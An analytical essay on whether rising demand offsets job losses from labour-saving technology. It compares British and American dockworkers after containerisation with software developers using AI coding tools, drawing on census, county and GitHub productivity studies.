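| Census | Dockers in work | Matched men in work | Difference, points | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 73.4% | 66.6% | +6.8 | ±5.3 |
| 1991 | 40.0% | 41.1% | −1.1 | ±6.5 |
| 2001 | 32.6% | 26.9% | +5.7 | ±7.4 |
| 2011 | 15.7% | 16.9% | −1.2 | ±7.3 |

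Employment fell steeply in both groups because the men were getting older. In 1981, when the job guarantee was still in force, dockers were more likely to be in work, and only 5.4 per cent were unemployed, against 11.8 per cent of the matched men. After that there is no clear difference between the groups. Dockers were no more likely to die early, or to move home in any decade. By 1991 dockers were slightly more likely to be permanently sick or disabled, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

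The number of dockers fell by almost half between 1971 and 1981, but few became unemployed. El-Sahli and Upward found that, of 36 manual occupations, dock work had the lowest rate of new entrants, and only five had a lower rate of leavers. As on the Pacific coast, much of the fall came from employers not hiring.

Many dockers did leave, though. El-Sahli and Upward write that dockers did not change occupation between 1971 and 1981, but by their own estimates 46 per cent of those still in work had done so. That was far below the 70 per cent of matched men, but it was a lot of people for a job with a lifetime guarantee. In the next decade the pattern reversed, and 71 per cent of dockers changed occupation against 60 per cent of the matched men. (Their summary for the LSE Business Review's *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* (2017) has this the wrong way round.)

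They attribute the reversal to the end of the Scheme in 1989, but the severance payments of the 1980s must also have contributed, because nearly 14,000 dockers left the register between 1980 and 1988. Nearly four-fifths of the dockers of 1970 had left before Parliament abolished the Scheme, so the 1991 results mostly describe men who took a payment and left while the guarantee still existed, and give little information about the men who lost their jobs in 1989.

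### Compared with whom?

El-Sahli and Upward conclude only that dockers fared "no worse" than similar men, which does not mean that dockers did well. Unskilled men did very badly in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, whether or not containers affected their jobs. Before any matching, dockers were 17.4 percentage points less likely to be in work in 1991 than manual workers in general. Matching is still the right method, because most of that gap comes from things that were true before 1971, such as the dockers' age. But the matched results measure only the extra harm of having been a docker.

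The larger problem is pay, which the Longitudinal Study does not record. A full-time docker in the mid-1960s earned about 30 per cent more than the average man, and by 1988 registered dockers earned nearly £150 a week more than other manual workers. The matched men had the same low formal skills but probably much lower wages. A docker who became a warehouseman would count as a success in the table because he was in work, even if his pay had dropped by a third. American research on people who lose their jobs finds that most of the lasting loss is in wages rather than employment.

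Redundancy money covered part of such a loss. The average payment of £32,700 would have made up a difference of £150 a week between a docker's pay and another manual worker's for about four years. Registered dockers were 47 on average in 1988, and a man of that age was 18 years from the state pension. Many who stayed on the docks were also worse off. The men Howson interviewed in London described worse terms after 1989, and former registered dockers did temporary work alongside permanent staff. Turnbull and Wass argue in *The Greatest Game no more* (1994) that registered dockers had good jobs before 1989 and that deregulation transformed the work that remained.

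Official figures from a survey of port employers suggest there was little casual work. Temporary workers never made up more than about 5 per cent of dock workers at the former Scheme ports between 1989 and 1992, and employers in London reported none. But the employers may have left out men supplied by labour agencies. Howson later studied two such agencies in London.

The first census in the series dates from 1971, by which time the register had already lost 30 per cent of its 1965 names. Nobody knows how those 19,000 or so men fared. El-Sahli and Upward point out that the men who stayed may have been those with the worst prospects elsewhere, in which case the results would exaggerate the harm. Howson's account of younger men taking severance supports this.

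The sample is also small. The margin of error for 1991 runs from 7.6 points worse than the matched men to 5.4 points better. By 2011 El-Sahli and Upward could trace only 123 of the original 397. The average docker in the sample would have been 83 by then, so the 2011 employment figures depend almost entirely on men who were very young in 1971. The evidence for no harm after 1981 is therefore weaker than the evidence for a benefit in 1981.

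### The guarantee and the cargo

If growing trade had protected the dockers, it should also have helped other workers in the same ports, who depended on the same cargo. El-Sahli and Upward tested this by following 424 men in the port industry who were not dockers and had no guarantee. They matched 409 of them to 28,269 similar men outside transport. In 1981 these port workers were no more likely to be in work than their matches, and no less likely to be unemployed. The dockers, who did have the guarantee, were 6.4 percentage points less likely to be unemployed, a difference too large to put down to chance.

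Port workers without the guarantee were 7.4 percentage points less likely than their matches to be in work in 2011, and correspondingly more likely to have retired, but the evidence is thin. Only 131 of the 424 men remained in the sample by then, and the differences in 1991 and 2001 were in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. Losing port jobs may have pushed some of the men into early retirement, but it is equally possible that some had pensions good enough to let them stop working.

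Demand grew, but by much too little to save the dockers' jobs. When Fowler announced the abolition, his opponent Michael Meacher said that productivity in the Scheme's ports had risen by 700 per cent in twenty years. Taken literally, that means each docker handled eight times as much cargo as before. The number of registered dockers had meanwhile fallen from 45,000 to 9,400, or 21 per cent of the earlier figure. Together, these figures imply that cargo at these ports had grown to about 1.7 times its earlier level, when it would have had to grow to eight times that level to keep every docker employed. This is only a rough estimate, because Meacher gave no source and the register counted men, not hours.

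Official tonnage figures also show modest growth. The Department for Transport's *UK Port Freight Statistics 2016* (2017) reports that total freight rose by 35 per cent between the early 1980s and 2000. By 2025 it had fallen to its lowest level since 1981. But total tonnage is a poor measure of dock work, because in the 1960s the oil port of Milford Haven handled more than half as much foreign cargo as London with about 190 dockers. Container traffic is more relevant. It grew by 10 per cent by weight in 2025 alone, but that growth came decades too late to help the men on the register in 1971.

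The guarantee gave dockers time, and it meant that employers and taxpayers had to pay them to leave. It did not create cargo, and neither did demand. El-Sahli and Upward suggest that job protection can reduce the long-term cost of technological change as well as delay it. Their results are consistent with this but don't show it, because the dockers' advantage had vanished by 1991 and there is no group of dockers without a guarantee to compare them with.

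Coal miners seem to offer such a comparison. A 1999 study of the same census data found that only a third of the men who were miners in 1981 had work ten years later, against half of other men of the same age, a gap of about 17 points. The dockers' gap in 1991 was the same size when they too were compared with men in general, before El-Sahli and Upward matched them to men with similar skills.

### The districts around the docks

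The results for places look much worse than the results for people. El-Sahli and Upward compared the share of adults in work in districts that had a major port in the 1960s with the share in the other districts of England and Wales, 1,366 in all. The two groups moved together between 1961 and 1971. After that, the share in port districts fell relative to the others, and compared with 1961 it was down 2.3 points in 1981, 4.3 in 1991, 5.2 in 2001 and 4.1 in 2011. Since the port districts had started about a point ahead, they were about three points behind in 2011.

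The container is a plausible cause. In 1964, 40 per cent of British exports came from within 25 miles of the port they left from, so many British factories stood to lose the advantage of being near a port, as New York's did. But port districts were often old industrial areas and might have declined anyway. The comparison also groups Felixstowe and Southampton, which gained container traffic, with London's docklands, so it averages ports that gained with ports that lost.

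Most of the jobs lost in Docklands were not dock jobs. The corporation set up to redevelop the area estimated that the port districts of East London lost 150,000 jobs between 1966 and 1976, a fifth of their total. The number of registered dockers in London fell by about 15,500 between 1965 and 1975. Even if all of those jobs had been in East London, nine-tenths of the loss must have come from other employers, and the closure of the docks can't explain all of that.

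Yet men who worked in port districts in 1971, but not in the ports or transport, hardly suffered. El-Sahli and Upward matched 19,031 of them to men working elsewhere, and the two groups' employment rates never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points in any census. Matching removes some of the gap, because the men in port districts already lived in poorer neighbourhoods. Some of the men probably found work elsewhere without moving house.

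The two results also cover different people. The district figures include every adult living there at each census. El-Sahli and Upward followed men who already had jobs in 1971, which leaves out women and anyone who started work later. Much of the damage may have fallen on the people left out, such as a boy who left school in Poplar in 1975, when the docks had almost stopped recruiting and the warehouses were moving out.

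## The places around the new container ports

Britain's old port districts fell behind the rest of the country after 1971, but cheaper shipping might have created jobs elsewhere, most likely around the new terminals. In the United States, trade moved a long way. Of the ten American ports with the most foreign trade in 1955, only Norfolk and Los Angeles are still among the ten largest. Manhattan and Newport News never adopted containers.

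Oakland adopted containers early because it supplied the Vietnam War, while San Francisco, across the bay, still did much of its port work by hand. Fortune (2017), drawing on a podcast by the journalist Alexis Madrigal, reported that by 1969 Oakland ranked second in the world for container tonnage and that its port brought the city a great deal of new business. But one city's success doesn't show whether ports cause growth, because a place that is about to grow has more reason to build one.

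### Harbours that happened to be deep

Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua (2018), in *The Local Impact of Containerization*, found a way round this problem for 3,023 American counties between 1950 and 2010. Container ships are much larger than the ships they replaced and sit lower in the water, so a port with a deep harbour could convert cheaply, while a shallow one had to pay for dredging. Before containers, great depth gave a port little advantage. In 1938 A. J. Sargent took a 30-foot channel as the minimum for modern ships, and most ships needed no more. Brooks and colleagues called a harbour very deep if it had at least 30 feet of water at the wharf in 1953.

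Their calculation has two steps, which in simplified form are

near a container port in 2010 = a × near a very deep harbour in 1953 + controls

population growth, 1950–2010 = b × predicted nearness to a container port + controls

Growth is the change in the natural logarithm of population. The controls include region, earlier population, distance to the ocean, the number and trade of nearby ports in the 1950s, roads and railways, and the share of workers in manufacturing. Brooks and colleagues sorted counties into three bands by distance from a container port (up to 100 kilometres, 100 to 200, and 200 to 300) and compared each band with counties further away. For the nearest band a was 0.54, so a very deep harbour within 100 kilometres made a county 54 percentage points more likely to end up that close to a container port. The number b then measures the growth that followed when ports adopted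 containers because their harbours suited them, not because business was already booming.

The method fails if deep harbours helped their surroundings in some way unrelated to containers, so Brooks and colleagues checked for this. Counties near very deep harbours had grown no faster than others between 1910 and 1950. Ports on the Great Lakes adopted containers although none was very deep. Harbour depth in that region had no relation to later population growth, as expected if depth matters only through containers. The results also held when the researchers left out every county within 300 kilometres of a naval base.

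### Many more people, somewhat more jobs

The table converts their estimates into percentages. Each figure is the extra growth compared with counties more than 300 kilometres from a container port. The population and income figures cover 1950 to 2010, and those for jobs and pay cover 1956 to 2011.

| Distance from a container port | Population | Jobs | Pay per worker | Median income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
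| Up to 100 km | +70% | +41% | +5% | +32% |
| 100–200 km | +33% | +13% | +4% | +12% |
| 200–300 km | +23% | +2% | +2% | +5% |

For the nearest counties b was 0.529, which means they had 70 per cent more people than they would otherwise have had (e^0.529 = 1.70), with a margin of error from 19 to 142 per cent. The gain for the furthest band is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and Brooks and colleagues found no effect beyond 300 kilometres.

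They published a revised version in the *Journal of Urban Economics* in 2021. In the data and code for their study, Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua (2024) report that containers made counties near container ports grow twice as rapidly as other coastal counties with ports. This closer comparison removes the worry that the 2018 figure mostly reflects the decline of remote farming counties. The two results are compatible. If the other port counties grew by 70 per cent in sixty years, a county growing at twice their yearly rate would have reached 1.7 × 1.7, or 2.9, times its original population, which is again 70 per cent more than if it had grown at their rate.

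The evidence on jobs is weaker. The margin of error for the estimated 41 per cent gain runs from a loss of 5 per cent to a gain of 110 per cent. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that jobs grew less than population, leaving about 17 per cent fewer jobs per resident than these counties would otherwise have had. But the job counts leave out farms, railways and government, and some newcomers may have been retired or commuted elsewhere. Pay per worker hardly differed between counties near the ports and counties far away. Family incomes did rise near the ports, but the figures cover everyone living there in 2010, including people who had moved in.

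The timing also does not fit well with cheaper trade as the main cause. By 1970 the nearest counties had gained almost 40 of the eventual 55 percentage points, measured in logarithms. Container services to Europe were then only four years old, and according to Bridgman's figures, American importers made most of their savings on freight after 1973. Early container shipping was largely domestic, which could explain some of the early gain. But people were also moving to the suburbs and the coasts in the 1950s and 1960s for other reasons, and a test that stops in 1950 cannot rule those reasons out. The true effect of the container is probably smaller than 70 per cent, and may be much smaller.

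These figures also don't show that the country as a whole gained jobs. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate new growth from growth that moved from one county to another. They argue that movement alone cannot explain the results, because half the population of 1950 would have had to relocate. That argument is weak, because the American population doubled over the period, and the extra 150 million people could have settled disproportionately near ports without any resident of 1950 moving.

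### Where there was room

The gains went mainly to places that had been fairly empty. Brooks and colleagues split the counties at the median of several measures from the 1950s and estimated the effect for each half. Within 100 kilometres of a container port the extra population growth was:

| Measure in the 1950s | Counties above the median | Counties below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Population density | +34% | +98% |
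| Manufacturing's share of jobs | +34% | +75% |
| Highways for each square kilometre | +10% | +85% |

None of the figures for counties above the median is clearly different from zero. Brooks and colleagues attribute the pattern mostly to land, because the open ground container terminals need is easier to find where land is cheap. A small town also gains proportionately more from cheap access to distant markets than a city with many local customers. The study's most direct measure of land prices, the values that tax officials assigned in 1956, showed no such pattern. But officials in different places assessed property so differently that this isn't strong evidence against the land explanation.

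The dockworkers were in crowded places. In New York they worked mostly in Manhattan and Brooklyn, the kind of counties where Brooks and colleagues found no clear gain. The study's distance bands also obscure the loss of dock work. Brooklyn is far less than 100 kilometres from Port Newark, so it counts as a county near a container port, although most of its dock work had gone.

The standard economic model that Brooks and colleagues use offers one explanation for why higher wages didn't follow. In the model, cheaper shipping makes a port area a better place to live, because goods cost less and local firms can sell to more customers. It also exposes those firms to distant competitors, which pulls wages down. People then move in until higher land prices cancel the advantage, so most of the gain goes to those who owned land near the port before the newcomers arrived.

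The United States spent about $8 billion, in 2015 dollars, on container facilities in the peak years from 1968 to 1973. Per year, that was roughly a quarter of what it spent on the interstate highways.

### More ships, no more people

Ducruet and colleagues asked a similar question about 553 port cities around the world and got a different answer. They counted ships rather than containers, using a register of ship movements in the first week of May each year. They also measured depth differently, counting the patches of sea deeper than 30 feet between three and five kilometres from each port, because ports can dredge channels but rarely dredge the open sea around them.

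Port cities with naturally deep water gained ships relative to other port cities after 1970, but not before. They gained fewer where hills, water and wetlands left little land to build on. But the main estimate is that doubling the number of ships raised a city's population between 1950 and 1990 by less than half a per cent, with a margin of error from a 9 per cent fall to an 11 per cent rise. That margin may be too narrow, because the estimate uses water depth to predict shipping, and depth does so only moderately well. Simple comparisons that don't use depth also found an effect close to zero.

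Ducruet and colleagues think a port's benefits and its local drawbacks roughly cancel out. The ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam take up more than 30 per cent of their metropolitan areas. Port trucks make up 85 per cent of truck traffic on some stretches of highway in Los Angeles, and shipping accounts for over half of Hong Kong's sulphur dioxide emissions. Between 1961 and 1973, while Seattle was converting to containers, its port quadrupled in area and its land use per ton of cargo nearly doubled.

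In their model, a city can even gain from losing shipping. When they simulated a Chinese programme of port investment in South Asia, Africa and Europe, Singapore lost about half its shipping, but its output rose by 1 per cent as land and workers moved into more productive businesses. That result depends on the model's assumption that displaced workers always find other jobs.

One reason the two studies disagree is that they cover different areas. Ducruet and colleagues measured the city that contains the port, while Brooks and colleagues measured every county within 100 kilometres, most of which have no terminal. A family living thirty kilometres from the port can get cheap goods and a warehouse job without the trucks and the smoke. *How Containerization Reshaped Global Trade* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same explanation, concluding that ports do not make their own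 cities grow but that nearby cities gain.

America may also differ from the rest of the world. The worldwide sample has only 40 American cities, too few for a separate estimate. When Ducruet and colleagues left out North America, the estimated effect on population fell slightly below zero, but it was still statistically indistinguishable from zero. American suburbs had more empty land to spread into than most port cities in Europe or Asia. The worldwide study also stops in 1990, while Brooks and colleagues found effects that grew until 2010.

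Brooks and colleagues studied 1,051 cities worldwide, and their results do not entirely agree with this account. Using harbour depth, they estimated that cities within 100 kilometres of a container port grew 36 per cent more by 2010. A simple comparison gave only 9 per cent, which was not clearly different from zero. Many cities in the sample have no port of their own, which fits the idea that neighbours gain. The sample covers only cities that had reached 300,000 people at some point by 2014, so fast-growing cities are over-represented.

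### The export boom of the 1970s

Population is an indirect measure of work. In *A Rising Tide?*, Gray and Wright (2022) looked instead at the employment rate, the share of people in a local labour market who have a job. Foreign ports opened container terminals one after another during the 1970s, and each opening made trade with that country easier. Gray and Wright used the opening dates to estimate how much the terminals increased imports and exports in each part of the United States.

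Over the decade, rising exports added 1.83 percentage points to the employment rate and rising imports took away 1.24, a net gain of about 0.6 points. All of the change was in manufacturing. In an earlier version of the study, Gray and Wright put the net gain at 250,000 manufacturing jobs. This is the best evidence from the container's history that demand replaced the lost work, though only for the economy as a whole. By one national count, which probably exaggerates the loss, the number of American dockworkers fell by about 69,000 between 1967 and 1986. On these figures, factories gained more than three jobs for every one lost on the docks.

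The comparison is limited because the container was only one cause of the trade growth of the 1970s, along with tariff cuts and rising incomes abroad. The gain was also mostly confined to that first decade. Consistent with this, Brooks and colleagues found that by 2011 manufacturing's share of jobs had fallen about as far near container ports as elsewhere. An offset that lasts ten years is more useful to a worker of 55 than to one of 25.

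The gains and losses also fell on different places, since the areas that exported more were mostly not the ones that faced new imports. Many more people moved into the exporting areas than left the importing ones, which Wright attributes largely to housing. Builders add houses when an area grows, but the houses remain when it declines, so they get cheaper and give people a reason to stay. The largest gains went to residents of areas with many new exports, a high rate of home ownership and little room to build, where rising demand pushed up house prices. Homeowners there gained, while a dockworker who rented would have paid higher rent.

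Gomtsyan studied American ports more directly in *Rise of the Machines*, a 2017 conference poster that used census data on 55 port areas from 1950 to 1980. In areas that began each decade with more longshoremen, the share of people working as longshoremen fell more after 1960, as expected, but unemployment also fell more. Gomtsyan concluded that new opportunities had outweighed the lost dock jobs.

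This result is preliminary and has a serious weakness. The calculation does not include the dates when ports adopted containers. It treats every year after 1960 as part of the container era and uses the number of longshoremen to stand for how much a port was affected. Anything else that happened to big port cities after 1960 would look like an effect of containers. The fall in unemployment also meets only the loosest of the usual standards for statistical significance, with about a 6 per cent probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference. Each area covers a whole local labour market, so Oakland's gain and San Francisco's loss probably cancel out within a single area.

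### Drivers and warehouses

Workers have to drive the containers inland, unpack them and store the goods, so trucking and warehousing are the obvious places to look for replacement jobs. National totals for those industries don't help much, because most American trucks carry goods that never cross an ocean and most warehouses would exist without imports.

Brooks and colleagues estimate that within 100 kilometres of a container port, the share of jobs in transport services rose by an extra 0.3 percentage points between 1956 and 2011, three times the average change across all counties. In a county with 100,000 jobs, that is 300 more. The category covers support work such as freight handling and towing, but not trucking companies or warehouses. Part of the gain may come from a change in definitions. The 2011 classification counts dock work in this category, while the older American system normally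 counted it under water transport. If the 1956 figures followed that practice, dockworkers appear in the later figure but not the earlier one.

The employers' consultant counted nearly 100,000 jobs at Los Angeles and Long Beach, including trucking, rail and warehouse work, but the container accounts only for the jobs that depended on cargo that would not otherwise have come. If that cargo was 21 per cent of the total, as Coşar and Demir estimated for American exports, the container would account for about 21,000 of the jobs. Under the thirteenfold estimate of Bernhofen and colleagues, which is much less reliable, it would account for more than 90,000.

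New York allows a rough check on whether trucking could have replaced the lost dock hours. The port handled about five million boxes in 2025, most of them forty feet long. If each of the 85 per cent that stay within 250 miles took one driver a full eight-hour day, drivers would work 34 million hours a year, almost exactly as many as the port's dockworkers lost between 1962 and 1995.

A day of work per container is a generous estimate, because a driver can often deliver a full container and bring back an empty one in the same shift. Trucks already carried much of the harbour's cargo in 1962, so many of these hours are not new. The traffic also came late, and on the same assumption, the containers of 1995 would have given drivers about 9 million hours of work, a quarter of the hours the docks had lost by then.

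### Whose jobs were they?

No study tracks whether American dockworkers who lost their work found jobs in trucking, warehousing or anything else. The county figures cover whoever lived in a county at each census, and Gray and Wright's employment rates include newcomers as well as earlier residents.

There are reasons to doubt that many dockworkers took the new jobs. On the Pacific coast the union's fund paid older men to retire, and they had little reason to start again as truck drivers. The export jobs were in factories, often in parts of the country with no docks. The counties that grew most had few people to begin with, so newcomers must have filled most of the jobs there. A longshoreman in Brooklyn could have driven to Newark, but New Jersey's docks gained little of the work that New York's lost.

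The British census study comes closest to an answer, but it has no data on pay. The registers in New York and on the Pacific coast listed workers by name, so a researcher with access to Social Security earnings records could in principle do a similar American study and trace what each worker was paid after leaving the docks.

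## Software development: the strongest case for rising demand

Rising demand has a better chance of making up for lost jobs in software than it had on the docks, because developers' pay is much of the cost of a custom program. Most organisations also have chores that a program could do if somebody wrote it.

Willison (2024) suggested early on that the price of writing code might fall so far that demand for custom programs, and for engineers, would soar. Svenja Gudell, chief economist of the job site Indeed, said that demand for workers was growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI, and gave software developers as her example (Fortune, 2026). A contributor to Fortune (2026) expects small firms and single departments to commission their own software, now that one developer with AI can do the work of a whole team. On this view, developer employment may end up above its earlier peak after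 a few quarters in which job cuts exceed new hiring.

### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of changes to a program that colleagues normally check before they are added to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

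Developers started using the tools in different months, which let He and colleagues estimate how much of the rise came from AI. They compared each person's output before and after first use with that of other developers in the same months, including 113 who never used the tools. They estimated that by April 2026 AI had raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time in early 2026, and could have come from better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated. AI therefore multiplied the company's productivity by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.1.

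The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The heaviest users tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive people may simply use the tools more. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older ones. The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. Spending on one AI tool reached $856 a month per developer, about 8 per cent of the median American developer's pay.

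The extra code had to go through review. Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and AI reviewed 84 per cent, up from 19 per cent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of merged changes, which makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, although reversals would not reveal code that works today but is hard to maintain.

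Total output grew faster than output per developer, which implies that about one and a half times as many people were submitting code by the end. At this company, demand more than offset the productivity gain. But the company sells customer-support software with AI features, and it may have been growing for reasons unrelated to the cost of code.

### From code to finished software

A merged change is still some way from a product that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison, since many of them were probably using AI out of the researchers' sight. The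 table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been, for a developer who uses every kind of tool:

| Stage of production | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

The 2.8 for commits adds up three separate estimates: 36 per cent for tools that complete code as the developer types, 109 per cent for agents that edit code while the developer watches, and 34 per cent for agents that work alone. The first group adopted its tools in 2022 and the others in 2025, so nobody in the study showed the whole 180 per cent gain. The estimates may also be too high because people tend to take up new tools when they are about to be busy. When Demirer and colleagues applied the same method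 to Docker, a tool without AI, they found a lasting rise of 23 per cent, part of which may come from this effect. However, they could not isolate what unattended agents add to releases, so 1.3 may be too low.

Much of the gain disappears on the way because each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. The researchers estimate the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, neither can replace the other at all. If code and human effort contribute equally to a stage, an elasticity of 0.25 means that even an unlimited supply of free code would raise that stage's output by only 26 per cent.

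Container cranes sped up the step that was holding ships back. AI has sped up coding, but the code now waits for people to review, test and release it. Those slower steps keep developers employed, but they also stop the price of finished software from falling very far, which limits how much new demand AI can create.

The limit may not last. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing within months. The GitHub data end in December 2025, and models have improved since. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect better AI to ease the remaining bottlenecks.

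### Who wants more software?

Bessen, who estimated the elasticities for cloth, steel and cars, thinks demand for software is still elastic. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026), he divided American software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of developers. Output per developer grew 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew about 9.3 per cent a year, faster than output per developer, so firms needed more developers.

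Bessen does not say which years the 9.3 per cent covers. If it applies to 2022–25, output rose by 31 per cent and output per developer by 19 per cent, implying 10 per cent more developers. If cheaper development had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 1.5 (ln 1.093 ÷ ln 1.06). But output was growing quickly long before AI could write code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for developers to come from AI products, robotics, connected devices and computer security, which firms would want even if code cost as much as before. Cargo on the Pacific docks in the 1960s also grew for reasons other than cheaper labour. So the true elasticity is probably lower than 1.5 and could be below one.

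Demirer and colleagues measured new software more directly by counting new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025 the number has risen sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, slightly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share had almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

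This also casts doubt on the evidence that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, presented at the Computex trade fair in 2026. According to AI World, he showed that code changes and new projects on GitHub had reached record levels. Both measure activity in the early stages of production, where AI has the largest effect and customers have not yet bought anything.

App stores leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which is where many optimists expect the growth. Rutt, in *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, thinks that total employment may rise, but questions whether price is what holds these companies back. His example is a manufacturer with 50 staff that has never built its own software because nobody there can specify what a program should do or manage the project, and cheaper code would not change that.

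Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, accepts that people will build far more software, but not that they will hire developers to do it. Many of the new programs come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who use AI directly and had never employed a developer. Their programs would raise the total number of programs without adding to developers' hours. The same thing could happen inside companies. The managers in the study by He and colleagues had the largest proportional gains from AI, perhaps because it let people who had written little code write more.

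### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends half the working week writing code, and AI makes this half 2.8 times as productive, as the GitHub estimate for commits would suggest. The other half, spent talking to users, designing, reviewing and testing, takes as long as before. A program that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 + 50/2.8, or about 68. The productivity multiplier for the whole job is 100 ÷ 68, or 1.47, so customers would have to buy 1.47 times as much software to keep developers' hours constant.

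If c is the share of hours that goes on code and g the productivity gain in coding, then

demand multiplier needed = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c/g)

The answer depends heavily on c. The last column shows how long output would take to grow by the required amount at Bessen's 9.3 per cent a year, if productivity did not rise again in the meantime:

| Share of hours spent on code | Demand needed, coding 2.8 times as productive | Demand needed, coding takes no time | Years to reach the first figure |
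|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.19 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.47 | 2.00 | 4.4 |
| 75% | 1.93 | 4.00 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 2.80 | No limit | 11.6 |

The official descriptions give no firm value for c. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, writing code is not developers' primary responsibility. But *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, counts developers as hands-on coders, based on how they describe their own duties. As a rough check, if releases are the finished product, the GitHub results of a 1.3-fold gain in releases and a 2.8-fold gain in commits fit the formula when c is about 36 per cent.

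These multipliers are much smaller than the 17.6 that the docks needed, which is the best reason to expect a different outcome. As long as a good part of the job still takes people as long as before, demand has to grow by only tens of per cent.

Price is the harder part of the optimists' case. When a firm has a program written for itself and developers' time is nearly the whole cost, a demand elasticity of one is enough to keep their hours constant. A software publisher also pays for sales staff, servers and support. If, for illustration, developers' pay were a fifth of the price, the 1.47-fold gain would make the product only 6 per cent cheaper. Demand would then need an elasticity of about 5.8, close to the figure for cars in 1910, to keep developers' hours constant. So the optimists' case relies mostly on custom software, which app stores do not record.

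The example also assumes that the other tasks get no faster. If AI doubled the speed of design, review and testing too, the half-and-half developer would finish the 100-hour program in 43 hours, and demand would have to grow to 2.3 times its current level.

### More developers, fewer programmers

The number of American developers has grown by more than 400,000 since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, reaching a record 2.5 million in February 2026, according to Bessen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections start from a much lower count, 1.72 million jobs in 2025, probably because they rely on employers' records while Bessen's monthly figure seems to come from a survey of households. The Bureau's previous projections, which the Bureau (2026) was still using in July, imply about 1.69 million jobs in 2024. On that count the occupation grew by only 1.4 per cent in a year. The Bureau has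 lowered its forecast from 15.8 per cent growth over 2024–34 to 10 per cent over 2025–35, still well above the 3 per cent it expects for all occupations.

Official statistics count computer programmers, who mainly write code, separately from developers, who work out what a program should do and design it. The number of full-time programmers fell 17 per cent, from 422,000 in 2022 to 352,000 in 2025, according to *Employed full time*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. The job title had been in decline for decades, so AI is at most part of the reason. Wagedex, a careers site that republishes the Bureau's figures, lists a projected further fall of 7.3 per cent by 2035.

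Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives a reason for the two jobs to diverge. An employer saves a whole salary by automating the last task in a job, but much less by automating one task among many, so employers invest more in automating jobs with few tasks. In a job of five equal tasks, automating one gives the worker a quarter more time for each of the others, and may make the worker more valuable. Accounting software similarly cut bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in an article on Slok's forecast.

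Crane and Soto looked at everyone in coding-intensive occupations, including developers and programmers. To allow for industries growing or shrinking, they calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. After this adjustment, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before it. Over three years, that would leave about 9 per cent fewer coders than otherwise.

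This slowdown is compatible with Bessen's record total. If software output grew by 9.3 per cent a year both before and after 2022, the rise in productivity growth from 3.9 to 6 per cent a year would have slowed growth in the number of developers from about 5 per cent a year to 3. Demand would then have grown fast enough to keep adding jobs, but the extra productivity would not yet have brought extra demand.

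Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, reports that American vacancies for developers rose by almost 15 per cent after Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, while vacancies in general fell by 7 per cent. Developer vacancies were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 per cent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. Some of that hiring probably comes from the boom in AI products, which would have needed developers whether or not code had become cheaper.

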